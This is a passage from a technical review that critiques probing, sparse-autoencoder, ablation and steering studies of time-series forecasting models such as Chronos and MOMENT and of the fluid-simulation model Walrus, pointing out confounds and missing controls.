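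The poor result for frequencies may be due more to the labels than to the networks. Two sine waves with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to the same series whichever is listed first. If the labels list the waves in the order in which the program drew them, no probe can recover that order. With two waves drawn in the same way, the best possible prediction for each frequency is the average of the two, which gives an R² of 0.5. With k waves, the R² is 1/k. Sorting the frequencies would solve this. The phases are also angles, so a linear regression would fail on them even if the network encoded them perfectly, for the reason that the phase circle illustrates.

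Comparing errors between concepts is also risky because mean squared error depends on the units. Suppose frequencies lie between 0 and 0.5 cycles per step, and jumps between −5 and 5. Always guessing the average frequency gives an error of about 0.02. A probe for the jump with an R² of 0.99 has an error of 0.08, four times as large, even though the frequency guess requires no learning from the model's activations. The formula that Pandey and colleagues use also adds up the errors for all the parameters of a concept, which puts a sum of several waves at a disadvantage against a single φ. Reporting an R² for each parameter would make the ranking meaningful.

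Comparisons within one concept are safer, because the labels are the same for both models. The advantage of Chronos over MOMENT is probably real, but training need not be the cause. If the pooling step averages over positions, then the average of the bin vectors in Chronos is a linear function of the histogram of the values. A weighted sum over the histogram can give, for example, the average square of the values, which carries information about their spread. The average of MOMENT's patch vectors, before the first layer, contains only eight averaged values. The bins could therefore give Chronos an advantage even without training, and probing untrained versions of both models would show whether they do.

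### Combining two concepts

Real series usually mix several patterns, so Pandey and colleagues built composite series, either by splicing a stretch of one concept into another or by adding the two. They then compared the sum of the activations for each concept alone with the activations for the composite. In Chronos, the cosine similarity was close to 1 in most layers, though lower in the first and last. For sine waves combined with level shifts, the summed activations matched much less well by a second measure, relative distance. The cosine similarity stayed high for series of 32 to 256 steps, except in the first and last layers for the shorter series. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the models combine concepts almost linearly, much as word embeddings do.

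A shared average could produce cosines like these with no composition at all. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector m of length 10 and a part of length 1 that depends on the series. Suppose also that the parts for the first concept, the second concept and the composite are all perpendicular to one another and to m. The composite then has nothing in common with its ingredients except m. The cosine is

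200 / (√402 · √101) = 0.993

If the composite's part were exactly the sum of the other two, the cosine would be 0.998. A plot on which both values look like 1 can't distinguish perfect composition from none. It is easy to check whether Chronos has a large common vector, and subtracting the average activation before comparing would remove it. Another useful control would be to compare the sum with the activations for the wrong composite. If the sum for a trend and a level shift matches the composite of AR(1) and a random walk nearly as well as it matches its own composite, the cosine isn't measuring composition.

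The abstract of the same paper, however, reports that probes get worse on composite series and that this reveals interference between concepts. The methods section describes a suitable test, which is to train a probe on one concept alone and apply it unchanged to composites. But the results section covers only the summed activations and the different sequence lengths, and gives no errors for the transferred probes.

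Both findings could nevertheless be true. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations for the two concepts, and suppose a probe reads the first parameter perfectly, so that w·h₁ + b = θ₁. If the composite's activation is exactly h₁ + h₂, the probe returns

w·h₁ + w·h₂ + b = θ₁ + w·h₂

and is wrong by w·h₂. This error disappears only if the probe's weights are perpendicular to everything in h₂, including any common vector. Perfect addition would therefore make most transferred probes fail. If w·h₂ is nearly constant, adjusting the offset b would repair the probe, and calling the problem interference would be misleading.

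The models' normalisation adds another error. Adding two unrelated series that each have a standard deviation of 1 gives a composite with a standard deviation of about 1.41. MOMENT divides by this, so a trend in the composite reaches the first layer with a slope 29% smaller than it had alone. A probe trained on the trend alone will underestimate the slope, even if the network keeps the two patterns perfectly separate. A fairer test would fit new probes to the composites and check whether their directions match the old ones.

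### Simple series that forecasting models get wrong

We might expect a model with clean, general features for trend and frequency to continue simple curves correctly. In the first Chronos paper, Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos-T5 accurately continued straight lines, sine waves and combinations of the two. It forecast exponential growth poorly, and it underestimated trends when given too little history. They suggest that the training data contained too few exponentials, and that taking logarithms before running the model might help, since this turns an exponential into a straight line. The range of the bins also prevents Chronos-T5 from forecasting a value more than 15 times the average absolute value of its input.

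*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic test of this kind on Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, using 28 types of simple series. Each model was given 208 values and had to forecast the next 48 without further training. Wiliński, Pandey and their colleagues probed different models, so the results don't apply directly to theirs. Chronos-2 embeds patches of real values and predicts quantiles, without the bins of Chronos-T5 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*).

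Chronos-2 had the most robust results of the three overall. The table gives its error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the historical average. The last column is the true series' average distance from the historical average, divided by the forecast's average distance from it. A value above 1 means the forecast stays too close to the historical average.

| Series | Error relative to historical average | True distance ÷ forecast distance |
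| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Sawtooth wave | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Fading sine wave | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Exponential | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| Chirp (changing frequency) | 1.06 | 1.97 |

Ghoroghchian and colleagues attribute many of the errors to a pull towards the historical average. As part of their evidence, they count how often a forecast errs in the direction of that average, which would be about half the time if there were no pull. Chronos-2's forecasts of straight lines do so 98% of the time, even though they are almost perfect. The count ignores the size of the errors, so the last column of the table is better evidence. It shows a strong pull for chirps, a moderate one for exponentials and almost none for straight lines.

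Normalisation doesn't make exponential growth impossible to learn. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponentials alone improved several measures by more than 50%. Fine-tuning on all 28 types at once produced only small gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an architectural bottleneck, although they accept that longer training might help.

A model that extends straight lines well and exponentials badly may have a feature for a constant slope but not for a constant growth rate. A probe for the slope would then succeed, and a researcher might report that the model represents trends linearly. Training the probe on growth rates, using a dataset of both straight lines and exponentials, would show whether the feature covers both kinds of trend.

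How easily a probe reads a parameter seems a poor guide to how well the model forecasts the pattern, even allowing for the faults in the error measure. Sums of sine waves were among the hardest concepts to read in the regressions, yet Chronos-T5 precisely forecasts even a mixture of three seasonal patterns. The coefficient φ was among the easiest to read, but a simple statistical model fitted to the data forecasts AR(1) series better than Chronos-T5 does.

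One possible explanation is that the models use attention to copy from earlier cycles, without representing the frequency as a number. This would work for a sawtooth as well as for a sine wave. It would work less well for a fading wave, where each cycle is smaller than the last, and fail for a chirp, where no earlier cycle has the right length. Chronos-2's errors follow this order, but none of these studies tested the mechanism. One way to investigate it would be to examine the models' attention patterns. Another is to use SAEs trained on the same models to find out which features the forecasts depend on.

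Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tested whether the models use information that is certainly in their input. They added a second series that ran 48 steps ahead of the one to forecast, so its latest values were the correct answer. For random walks, this reduced the error of Chronos-2 only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. When they instead supplied the same values as known future data, Chronos-2 forecast almost perfectly. They found a similar weakness with water levels at two places on the Delaware River, about 14 hours apart. Adding the upstream series improved the accuracy of Chronos-2 by 5.9% and of a linear model with 840 parameters by 24.2%. Since the leading series is an input, a linear probe could presumably read it from the early layers of Chronos-2, but the model makes little use of it when forecasting.

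## Sparse autoencoders on forecasting models

Probes and steering vectors require the experimenter to choose a feature in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. The boldest claim about continuous data is based on an SAE. *TimeSAE*, an ICLR 2026 abstract, describes one trained on the activations of the largest MOMENT model. Its sparsity is 99.9%, meaning that about one in a thousand features is active at a time, and it reconstructs the activations with an R² of 0.79. Steering with particular features produces "predictable, linear" shifts in the forecasts. According to the abstract, these results confirm the linear representation hypothesis for time series and demonstrate that "complex physical dynamics can be disentangled into atomic signals".

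A separate method, also called *TimeSAE* (Oublal and colleagues, 2026), learns sparse concepts that explain a black-box model's predictions from the outside, so it has little bearing on how activations encode features.

### Reconstruction as evidence of linearity

An SAE's output is always a sum of fixed directions, so a good reconstruction shows only that such a sum can approximate the activations, which is possible even when the feature lies on a curve. On the phase circle, for example, the activations are cos(p)·u + sin(p)·v. An SAE limited to one of the four directions u, v, −u and −v at a time would pick the one with the largest dot product, so u would cover phases from −45° to 45°, v would cover 45° to 135°, and so on. Over the whole cycle, its reconstruction would have an R² of 0.82, or 0.95 with eight evenly spaced directions.

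The SAE in this example scores higher than the one trained on MOMENT, although no single direction represents the phase. Its features would also look interpretable, because each responds to one quarter of the cycle. A researcher could easily report one circular quantity as four atomic signals. Engels and colleagues found this splitting in language models.

A fairer test would compare the SAE with an autoencoder that has the same number of active values but a non-linear decoder. For activations on the circle, such a decoder needs only one number, the phase, to reconstruct each activation exactly. If the non-linear autoencoder did no better than the SAE on MOMENT, that would be some evidence for linearity. The abstract doesn't mention such a comparison.

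The 21% of the variance that the SAE doesn't reconstruct could be noise, or it could contain features that aren't directions. Its size is a poor measure of its importance, because activations may vary a lot in ways that hardly affect the forecast, such as with the position of a patch, and only slightly in ways that matter. Running MOMENT on the reconstructed activations and measuring how much worse its output becomes would show how much the lost information matters.

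The sparsity figure means little without the dictionary size. An SAE with 64 of its 8,192 features active is 99.2% sparse. Adding 56,000 features that never activate would raise this to 99.9% without changing the reconstructions.

### Linear shifts under steering

Steering is better evidence than reconstruction, but a linear response to it is less informative than it sounds. If f is the forecast, h the activation and v the steering direction, then for a small strength α

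f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α·(rate of change of f along v)

This holds for any smooth network and any direction, including a random one. Doubling α therefore doubles the shift whether or not v represents anything. The useful controls are random vectors of the same length and values of α large enough for the approximation to fail. It would also help to test whether a feature has the same effect on many series.

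Some physical features should change the forecast non-linearly. Suppose a feature controls the phase of a forecast sine wave. At a point where the wave is at 0 and rising, advancing the phase by 90° raises the forecast to 1, and advancing it by 180° brings it back to 0. Judged by forecast values, a feature that controls phase perfectly would therefore look less linear than one that adds the same fixed bump to every forecast.

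The abstract also describes the features as "orthogonal control knobs". This may mean that the dictionary directions are nearly orthogonal, which would be unsurprising because two random directions in MOMENT's 1,024-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.03. It may instead mean that each feature changes one property of the forecast without affecting the others. That would support the intervention form of the hypothesis for those features, although a feature that can be controlled separately could still be a combination of simpler ones.

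### Removing features from Chronos-T5

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, describes a similar experiment in more detail. The model is the largest Chronos-T5, with 710 million parameters, which reads and writes bins instead of real values. Mishra trained TopK SAEs, which replace the usual sparsity penalty with a fixed limit k on the number of active features:

z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc, k)

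x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

In the first line, the encoder matrix W_enc computes one number per feature from the activation x, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. In the second, the decoder sums the dictionary directions (the columns of W_dec), weighted by z. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Each SAE has 8,192 features for a 1,024-dimensional activation, with k = 64. Mishra trained one SAE at each of six points: encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, decoder blocks 11 and 23, and the output of decoder block 11's cross-attention to the encoder.

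Mishra ablated a feature by setting its entry in z to zero, decoding the result and putting it back into the model in place of x. He tested this on the ETT data, a standard benchmark of electricity transformer readings, and measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of sampled forecasts with the true value. Lower scores are better, and the score equals the absolute error when all the samples agree.

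All 392 ablations were in the encoder, and every one increased the error. In a second experiment, Mishra removed features cumulatively. The last column of the table gives the CRPS after the first feature was removed and after all the features in the row were removed.

| Encoder block | Features | Median increase | Largest increase | Standard deviation | CRPS, cumulative removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
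| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, more data | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

Mishra concludes that the model uses the information in every tested feature and can't recover it from the other features. The most important features would be in the middle of the encoder.

### What the ablations are compared with

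Mishra calculates each effect as the CRPS after the ablation minus the "original" CRPS. The ablated forecast comes from the SAE's reconstruction with one feature missing. If the original forecast comes from the model without the SAE, the measured effect has two parts:

effect = (one feature removed − SAE intact) + (SAE intact − no SAE)

The second part is the damage from imperfect reconstruction, which is the same for every feature at a given layer and almost certainly positive. Mishra does not describe a forecast with the SAE intact or report the reconstruction error for any of the six SAEs.

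Judging by the published numbers, the reference appears to have been the model without the SAE. In the larger run at block 23, each of the 200 single-feature ablations raised the CRPS by nearly the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet removing 200 features cumulatively had almost no effect, with a CRPS of 3.59 after the first removal and 3.58 after the last. Both results make sense if inserting the SAE raised the CRPS from about 1.2 to about 3.6 and none of the 200 features mattered noticeably. This is an inference, not something Mishra reports, and a single run with the SAE intact would settle it.

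If the inference is right, it means very little that all 392 effects are positive. Removing 64 features at block 23 improved the forecast from 3.62 to 2.73, but both values would then be far worse than the untouched model's, and the removal would only have made a bad reconstruction somewhat less harmful. Mishra found the improvement paradoxical and suggested that the features serve other kinds of data and interfere on ETT. Mishra also treats the larger run as confirmation, although the improvement vanished there.

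An offset can't explain the largest effects at blocks 5 and 11, because the median feature there has an effect of only about 1. The cumulative experiment also keeps the SAE in place throughout, so the rise from 2.61 to 25.32 at block 11 must come from removing features. The results are still open to doubt, however, because removing feature 4616 alone raises CRPS by 38.61, which is more than the total CRPS after 64 features are removed. Mishra ranked features by the size of their decoder vectors in both experiments, so the 64 probably include feature 4616. If so, removing it with 63 others does less damage than removing it alone.

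The effect may arise because feature 4616 is active nearly all the time, so setting it to zero removes a large constant from the activation and puts the model in a state that no input produces. Replacing the feature's value with its average would avoid this. The effect may also come from the small sample, since the 64-feature runs used only 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. When Mishra repeated the test at block 23 with eight times as many forecasts, the largest effect fell from 11.65 to 2.44. Mishra did not repeat the block 11 test this way, and describes the small runs as statistically limited.

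### Important features in redundant layers

Mishra calls the middle of the encoder a "computational bottleneck". This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), who report in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* that every model they tested tolerated the removal of entire layers, and that the redundancy was in the middle layers. Wiliński and colleagues had also found that layers 10 to 13 of the large Chronos model have closely similar activations, and Mishra's block 11 falls in that range.

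Both findings could be correct, because the two ablations remove different things. Removing layer 11 removes only what that layer adds to the activation and leaves what earlier layers added. Removing a feature from the activation after layer 11 deletes it regardless of which layer added it. A large effect from removing a feature therefore shows that later layers depend on the information, but not that the middle of the encoder computed it. Mishra's results would fit a feature that layer 2 added and the next nine layers passed on unchanged.

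Bao and colleagues also traced two common faults of these models to specific attention heads. One is a bias towards seasonal patterns, and the other is "parroting", or copying stretches of the past into the forecast. The parroting result fits the suggestion that forecasting models can continue a wave without representing its frequency as a number. An SAE trained on the activations might then contain no frequency feature that matters, because the forecast would depend on a rule about where to copy from.

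### Labels for the features

To find out what the features respond to, Mishra ran synthetic series through the model and correlated each feature's activity with known properties, such as trends, level shifts and frequency. Mishra left features unlabelled if their best correlation fell below a threshold, as it did for 82.8% of the 49,152 features. The labelled share was 4.9% at encoder block 5, 25.8% at block 11 and 59.8% at block 23. Mishra interprets this as a hierarchy in which the last encoder block is the richest in meaning, even though the middle one matters most to the forecast.

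A simpler explanation is that each SAE used a different share of its dictionary. The share of features that were ever active was 4.8% at block 5, 23.3% at block 11 and 54.0% at block 23, each just below the labelled share. Unless the two sets of figures come from very different data, nearly every active feature got a label, and most of the unlabelled ones were never active. The layers would then differ in how many features their SAEs used, not in how meaningful those features are. A test that labels almost every active feature is probably also too lenient.

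Some of the labels look doubtful. At block 11, 1,024 features are labeled as upward level shifts and fewer than ten as downward ones, but a model that detects abrupt changes should need both. A feature that responds to high values would also correlate with an upward shift, because the values after the shift are above the series' average. The SAE may therefore have split one continuous quantity, the level of the series, into hundreds of features. Testing the features on a series that rises slowly to the same height would show whether they respond to the abrupt shift or to the high values.

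Mishra concludes that Chronos-T5 relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than on recognising periodic patterns. This conclusion is based on the feature labels and ablations at block 11, but Mishra doesn't give the labels of the 64 ablated features. The conclusion would be stronger if ablating level-shift features did more damage than ablating equally active features with other labels.

In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to Chronos-2. This model takes patches of real values as input, so it is a more direct test of continuous data. They found sparse features that align with coherent temporal patterns and present the work as an initial step. Heap and colleagues obtained comparably interpretable features from language models with random weights, so the same analysis of an untrained Chronos-2 would show how much of this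 alignment comes from training.

### A forecaster without superposition

Yıldırım instead used SAEs to find out whether a forecasting model needs superposition at all. The model was a PatchTST with a single transformer layer, trained separately for each dataset and forecast length. It performed about as well as published three-layer versions on most of the data, but did worse on road traffic and one of the ETT series. The SAEs took their input from the middle of the layer's MLP, which is 32 to 256 units wide, and their dictionaries were 0.5, 1 and 4 times that width.

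If the MLP stores many features in superposition, a larger dictionary should recover more of them, and forecasts made from the reconstruction should improve. Yıldırım replaced the activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in forecast error. On average, the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214%. The table gives results for 336-step forecasts on four of the datasets.

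| Data | MLP width | Change in error, half-size | Change in error, four times | Active features, four times | Never active, four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 128 | −0.03% | −0.08% | 3.1 | 1.6% |
| Electricity | 256 | +2.82% | +2.59% | 2.1 | 2.2% |
| Traffic | 192 | +2.99% | +1.23% | 1.6 | 65.8% |
| ETTh1 | 32 | +0.04% | −0.02% | 9.5 | 3.9% |

Large parts of the bigger dictionaries were inactive only for the three longer forecasts on the traffic data, although Yıldırım's abstract describes this inactivity more generally. In all other cases, at least 93% of the features were active at some point, so the active features far outnumbered the MLP's dimensions. Yıldırım argues that these extra features improve the reconstruction without affecting the forecast.

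The second test multiplied the ten most active features by five. The forecasts moved by 0.031 on average and by 0.061 at most, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. For comparison, the model's average error on ETTh1 is about 0.4 for the shortest forecasts. If the original forecasts in this test also came from the model without the SAE, reconstruction error would tend to make the effect look larger than it is, so it still seems safe to conclude that the effect is small.

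The result is less clearly about superposition, because the forecast may not depend much on how the MLP's activations vary. For the longest electricity forecasts, the smallest SAE had fewer than one active feature per patch on average, yet using it raised the error by only 2%. Yıldırım checked that the MLP matters by setting its activations to zero, but this also removes any constant that the rest of the network relies on. Replacing the activations with their average would be a better check. The SAEs Yıldırım trained with the strongest sparsity penalty come close to doing this. Almost none of their features were ever active, so they return little more than a constant. If forecasts made with these SAEs are nearly as good as the originals, the MLP contributes little information about any particular series, and the choice of dictionary could not have affected the forecasts much.

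Even if Yıldırım is right that the model has no superposition, this wouldn't count against the linear representation hypothesis, because superposition is only one way of storing linear features. A network with five features and 16 dimensions can give each feature its own perpendicular direction, which is the simplest case of linear representation and satisfies even the strong form. Yıldırım argues that these benchmarks don't require much of a model, noting that DLinear, a purely linear forecaster, does about as well as many transformers on them. If the best forecast is close to a weighted sum of past values, a network gains little from non-linear features.

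The dictionary test can't rule out curved features either. In the circle example, enlarging the dictionary from four directions to eight cuts the reconstruction error from 18% of the variance to 5%, although the circle occupies only two dimensions and there is no superposition. Yıldırım's reconstruction errors also fell as the dictionary grew, in some cases by about half. This could reflect overlapping linear features, a finer approximation of a curve, or a more flexible SAE.

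These results don't directly contradict Mishra's. A single-layer model trained on one dataset may need far fewer features than a 710-million-parameter model trained on many. Also, the SAE at encoder block 5 of Chronos-T5 had only about 390 active features, fewer than the 1,024 dimensions, so it shows no sign of superposition. The SAE at block 23, however, had about 4,400 active features.

### Ablations with the missing control

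Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, also ablate features in PatchTST, but they control for reconstruction error, which Mishra's experiment did not. They compare the forecast from the full reconstruction with the forecast from the same reconstruction minus one feature, so reconstruction error affects both equally. As a further check, they subtract the feature's contribution from the original activation, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

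They also chose features that track a simple physical property, such as the steepness or variability of a patch, and paired each with a control feature that tracks the property less well but is active about as often. Some of the chosen features came from a dictionary shared by all the variables in the data, and others from a dictionary for one variable. On all three ETT datasets, removing the chosen shared features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For the single-variable features, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two.

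This is more convincing than 392 positive effects without a control, but it covers only a dozen selected features and the inputs that activated them most. It supports a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some dictionary directions correspond to recognisable properties and affect the forecast. Liu and Xie claim no more than that, and say they do not assume the activations have a unique decomposition into true factors.

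Liu and Xie's comparison of five types of SAE also shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to what the features represent. On the ETTh2 data, the SAE with the largest reconstruction error had the highest correlation with physical properties, 0.75, against 0.57 for the SAE with the smallest error. Faithful reconstruction also required many active features. The SAEs had roughly 200 to 300 of 2,048 features active at a time, or about 85% to 90% sparsity. On ETTh1, replacing the activations with their reconstructions changed the forecasts by 0.5% to 1.1% of the forecast variance. The SAE trained on MOMENT, with 99.9% sparsity, is at the other end of this trade-off between fidelity and sparsity.

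Liu and Xie repeated the comparison on DLinear. The reconstructions changed its forecasts by 0.7% to 0.9% of the variance, about the same as for PatchTST. DLinear has no non-linear processing to form abstract features, so its dictionary can only describe linear functions of the input. An SAE that reconstructs a transformer's activations equally well could also be describing only linear functions of the input.

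### Structure built into the dictionary

Standard SAEs treat each position in a sequence separately. *Priors in Time* (2025), which examines SAEs for language models, argues that the SAE training objective amounts to assuming that features are independent across positions and that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position. Both assumptions fit time series badly. A trend that lasts for a hundred steps is presumably one feature that stays active, and a sudden jump may need more features than a flat stretch, though a TopK SAE with k = 64 allows 64 for each.

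Liu and Xie measured how often the active features change by comparing the 24 strongest features of neighbouring patches. With a standard SAE on ETTh1, about 7 or 8 were the same in both. Their own SAE, which adds the single-variable dictionaries and a penalty on changes between similar patches, raised this to about 10. On ETTh2 the number rose from about 15 to 19. If the features were the elementary signals behind the series, we would expect most of them to persist from one patch to the next, at least when the series is changing little. The improvement seems to come mostly from dividing the dictionary. Removing the single-variable dictionaries raised the rate at which features changed between neighbouring patches by 39% to 69%, while removing the penalty raised it by only about 6%. The forecasting model was the same in each case, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model represents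 lasting signals.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from 48 hours of intensive-care records covering more than 130 variables. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary can be active in up to four time windows and involves a short list of variables. Part of the training loss pushes each entry towards variables from a single clinical system, such as the kidneys or the heart and circulation.

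Four clinicians rated the resulting concepts as plausible, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40. In tests that removed the inputs each explanation method ranked as most important, the new SAE did best on four of the five networks. It may well be useful to doctors, but its dictionary requires extended episodes and grouping by organ system, so finding them in the results doesn't show that the networks organise their activations that way. Within each window, the decoder still adds up fixed directions, as every other SAE in these studies does. Yeo and colleagues, like the others, don't compare it with a decoder that could follow a curve.

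## Steering the fluid-simulation model Walrus

Fluid simulations allow a stricter test of steering than time series do, because known equations determine how velocity, pressure and the other fields change together. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) applied the difference-of-means method to Walrus, a physics foundation model. They concluded that single directions in its activations control vortices, diffusion and the speed of a simulation, and that directions found in one physical system also work in others.

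### Walrus and its training data

Most of Walrus's training data comes from The Well (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), a collection of simulations. Its 16 datasets total 15 terabytes and cover subjects ranging from sound waves to exploding stars. Each simulation is a series of snapshots that give the value of every field at every grid point.

Walrus receives several successive snapshots and predicts the change to the next one. Running it on its own predictions produces a longer simulation, called a rollout. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) reports that Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 40 blocks, and that it represents a two-dimensional snapshot as a 32 × 32 grid of tokens. Each block has one attention layer for time and another for space.

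The main steering experiments use shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other in opposite directions. The boundary between two layers is unstable and can roll up into vortices. The simulations solve

∂u/∂t = −u·∇u − ∇p + ν∇²u

∂s/∂t = −u·∇s + D∇²s

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity, and s the concentration of a tracer, such as a dye, with diffusivity D. The fluid is incompressible, so ∇·u = 0. The Reynolds number is 1/ν and the Schmidt number is ν/D. The tracer doesn't appear in the first equation, so it follows the flow without affecting it. The dataset has 28 combinations of Reynolds and Schmidt number, with 40 starting conditions for each.

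### From two averages to a steering vector

Fear and colleagues recorded activations from the last block before the decoder, which turns activations back into physical fields. Let a_i be the activation at position i = (t, w, h), where t is the time step and w and h give the place on the grid. It has C numbers, one per channel. They first standardised it with the mean ā_i and standard deviation σ_i at that position:

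â_i = (a_i − ā_i)/σ_i

They then averaged over simulations with and without a feature, and subtracted:

Δ_i = (average of â_i with the feature) − (average of â_i without it)

The full difference tensor Δ contains a separate vector for every position and time step. For some experiments, they also averaged it over all N positions to get a single vector of C numbers:

Δ̄ = (1/N)·(sum of Δ_i over all i)

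At every prediction in the rollout, they added the difference at strength α,

a′ = a + α·‖a‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

and rescaled a′ to the original length of a. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, rescaling leaves 89% of the original activation, and with α = 1 it leaves 71%. Strong steering therefore also erases part of the state it is supposed to modify.

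The standardisation may matter too, because the published formula adds a standardised difference to raw activations. If σ_i varies between channels, the steering vector is not the difference of means in raw activation space, where it is applied. Yao and colleagues warned about this kind of mismatch.

The vortex direction comes from comparing 18 simulations with vortices to 10 with smooth, parallel (laminar) flow, one for each of the 28 parameter combinations. Four of the 10 laminar flows have the highest Reynolds number, compared with three of the 18 flows with vortices, so the difference between the groups may also contain some information about viscosity.

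### Vortices, diffusion and speed

The table summarises the effects. The experiments on systems other than shear flow are those that used the averaged vector.

| Direction | System steered | Added | Subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vortex | Shear flow | Vortices form in laminar flow | Existing vortices fade |
| Diffusion | Shear flow | Boundaries blur | Boundaries sharpen |
| Speed | Shear flow | A vortex forms earlier | It forms later |
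| Vortex | Fluid heated from below | Convection starts earlier and grows larger | Convection weakens |
| Vortex | Compressible gas | More and larger swirls | Fewer and smaller swirls |
| Speed | Compressible gas | Shock fronts move faster | They move more slowly |
| Vortex | Chemical reaction–diffusion | Gliders become spirals | – |

Removing vortices is weaker evidence than creating them. Because Walrus predicts changes, an edit that only pushed those changes towards zero would leave the flow in its smooth starting state. To address this, Fear and colleagues added the vortex direction to laminar flows. Strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced small disturbances, and 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

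The diffusion direction comes from two simulations with the same viscosity but different tracer diffusivities, 0.0001 and 0.000002. Adding it blurred the tracer, smoothed the horizontal velocity and widened the areas of low pressure. The tracer is passive, so its diffusivity can't affect velocity or pressure. The coordinated changes across the fields, which Fear and colleagues regard as encouraging, are therefore a bad sign in this case. The steered model seems to smooth everything, which is closer to raising the viscosity or simply blurring the picture.

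Fear and colleagues found the speed direction by comparing simulations at the normal frame rate with the same simulations at every second frame. Since the vector is added just before the decoder, it may work by enlarging the change that Walrus predicts at each step, which would still be a linear representation of speed. If steering changes only the speed, every steered frame should match a later frame of the unsteered run in all its fields. They don't report this comparison. In the gas, adding the speed direction also produced swirls along a shock front, and the comparison would show whether those swirls would have appeared later without steering.

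### A picture of a vortex or a direction

The full tensor has 1,024 vectors per time step, so it can encode an average vortex at the location where vortices usually form in these simulations. Steering MOMENT with a separate vector for every patch has the same problem.

In one laminar flow, adding the full tensor at α = 0.2 produced a large vortex, with matching changes in pressure and velocity. Subtracting it inverted the changes in pressure and vertical velocity, but the pressure should have become more uniform if subtraction reduced rotation. Fear and colleagues acknowledge that the inversion doesn't fit a linear response, in which adding the tensor strengthens a feature and subtracting it weakens that feature. In the fluid heated from below, both adding and subtracting the full tensor increased convection, and the areas of high and low pressure appeared to swap.

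A wave pattern in the tensor would explain both results. Suppose adding the tensor creates a small disturbance ε·cos(kx) along the boundary between two layers. Subtracting it then creates −ε·cos(kx), which is the same wave shifted by half a wavelength. An unstable flow amplifies either wave, so both signs produce vortices or convection cells, but in different places. The sign of the steering vector would then control the phase of the disturbance rather than the amount of rotation.

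A cosine averages to zero over each full wavelength, so averaging over positions removes such patterns. The averaged vector behaved more like a concept direction. Adding it to the same laminar flow produced a vortex, and subtracting it gave a smooth flow without inverting the pressure. But its effect was weaker, and even at α = 0.7 the vortex was smaller and less well formed than the one the full tensor produced at α = 0.2. Only the averaged vector tests a direction in the strict sense, so its vortices are better evidence for the hypothesis than the more striking ones from the full tensor. One direction may also be too few for some features. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that steering the direction of motion took about 20 probe directions.

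### Gliders and spirals

The result for the chemical system is the most surprising because the system has no flow and therefore no vortices. Two substances react and diffuse, and the pattern they form depends on the rate f at which one enters and the rate k at which the other leaves. Adding the vortex direction at α = 0.1 turned moving spots called gliders into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation shared across physical systems.

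The vortex direction might instead produce spirals from gliders because any vector that pushes Walrus away from gliders leads it to the nearest pattern it was trained on. Of the six types of pattern in the Well, spirals (f = 0.018, k = 0.051) have the closest settings to gliders (f = 0.014, k = 0.054). If the vortex direction represents rotation, it should also tend to produce spirals from the other four types, and it should have a large component along a direction computed from gliders and spirals themselves. It would be useful to test both predictions.

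### Controls and physical tests

Fear and colleagues don't report any tests of steering with random vectors, which is a serious omission for systems this unstable. Ohana and colleagues describe the transition to turbulence in shear flow as highly sensitive to outside disturbances, so steering with a random vector might also produce a vortex. The results with different starting conditions are consistent with this. Flows close to forming vortices needed only a small α, while flows far from it needed much larger values, which completely distorted the pressure and vertical velocity and sometimes still produced no vortex.

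Steering might introduce a valid disturbance whose growth Walrus then simulates correctly, make Walrus simulate altered but consistent physics, or change only the appearance of the flow. To test this, one could steer for a few steps, stop, and continue from the resulting state with both an ordinary numerical solver and the unsteered Walrus. If both develop the same vortex, the first explanation is probably right.

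The equations also supply a test that requires no solver. Let ω be the vorticity, which measures local rotation. In two dimensions, the first shear-flow equation implies

d/dt ∫ω² = −2ν∫|∇ω|²

where the integrals cover the whole periodic domain. The left side is the rate of change of the enstrophy, the total squared vorticity. The right side can't be positive, so enstrophy never increases. A real vortex in these simulations gathers up rotation that the sliding layers already had. If steering raises the enstrophy above its starting value, then Walrus has added rotation that the equations forbid. Fear and colleagues report no numerical measurement of vorticity, and no check that the steered flow remains incompressible or conserves what it should. They rely on how the fields look.

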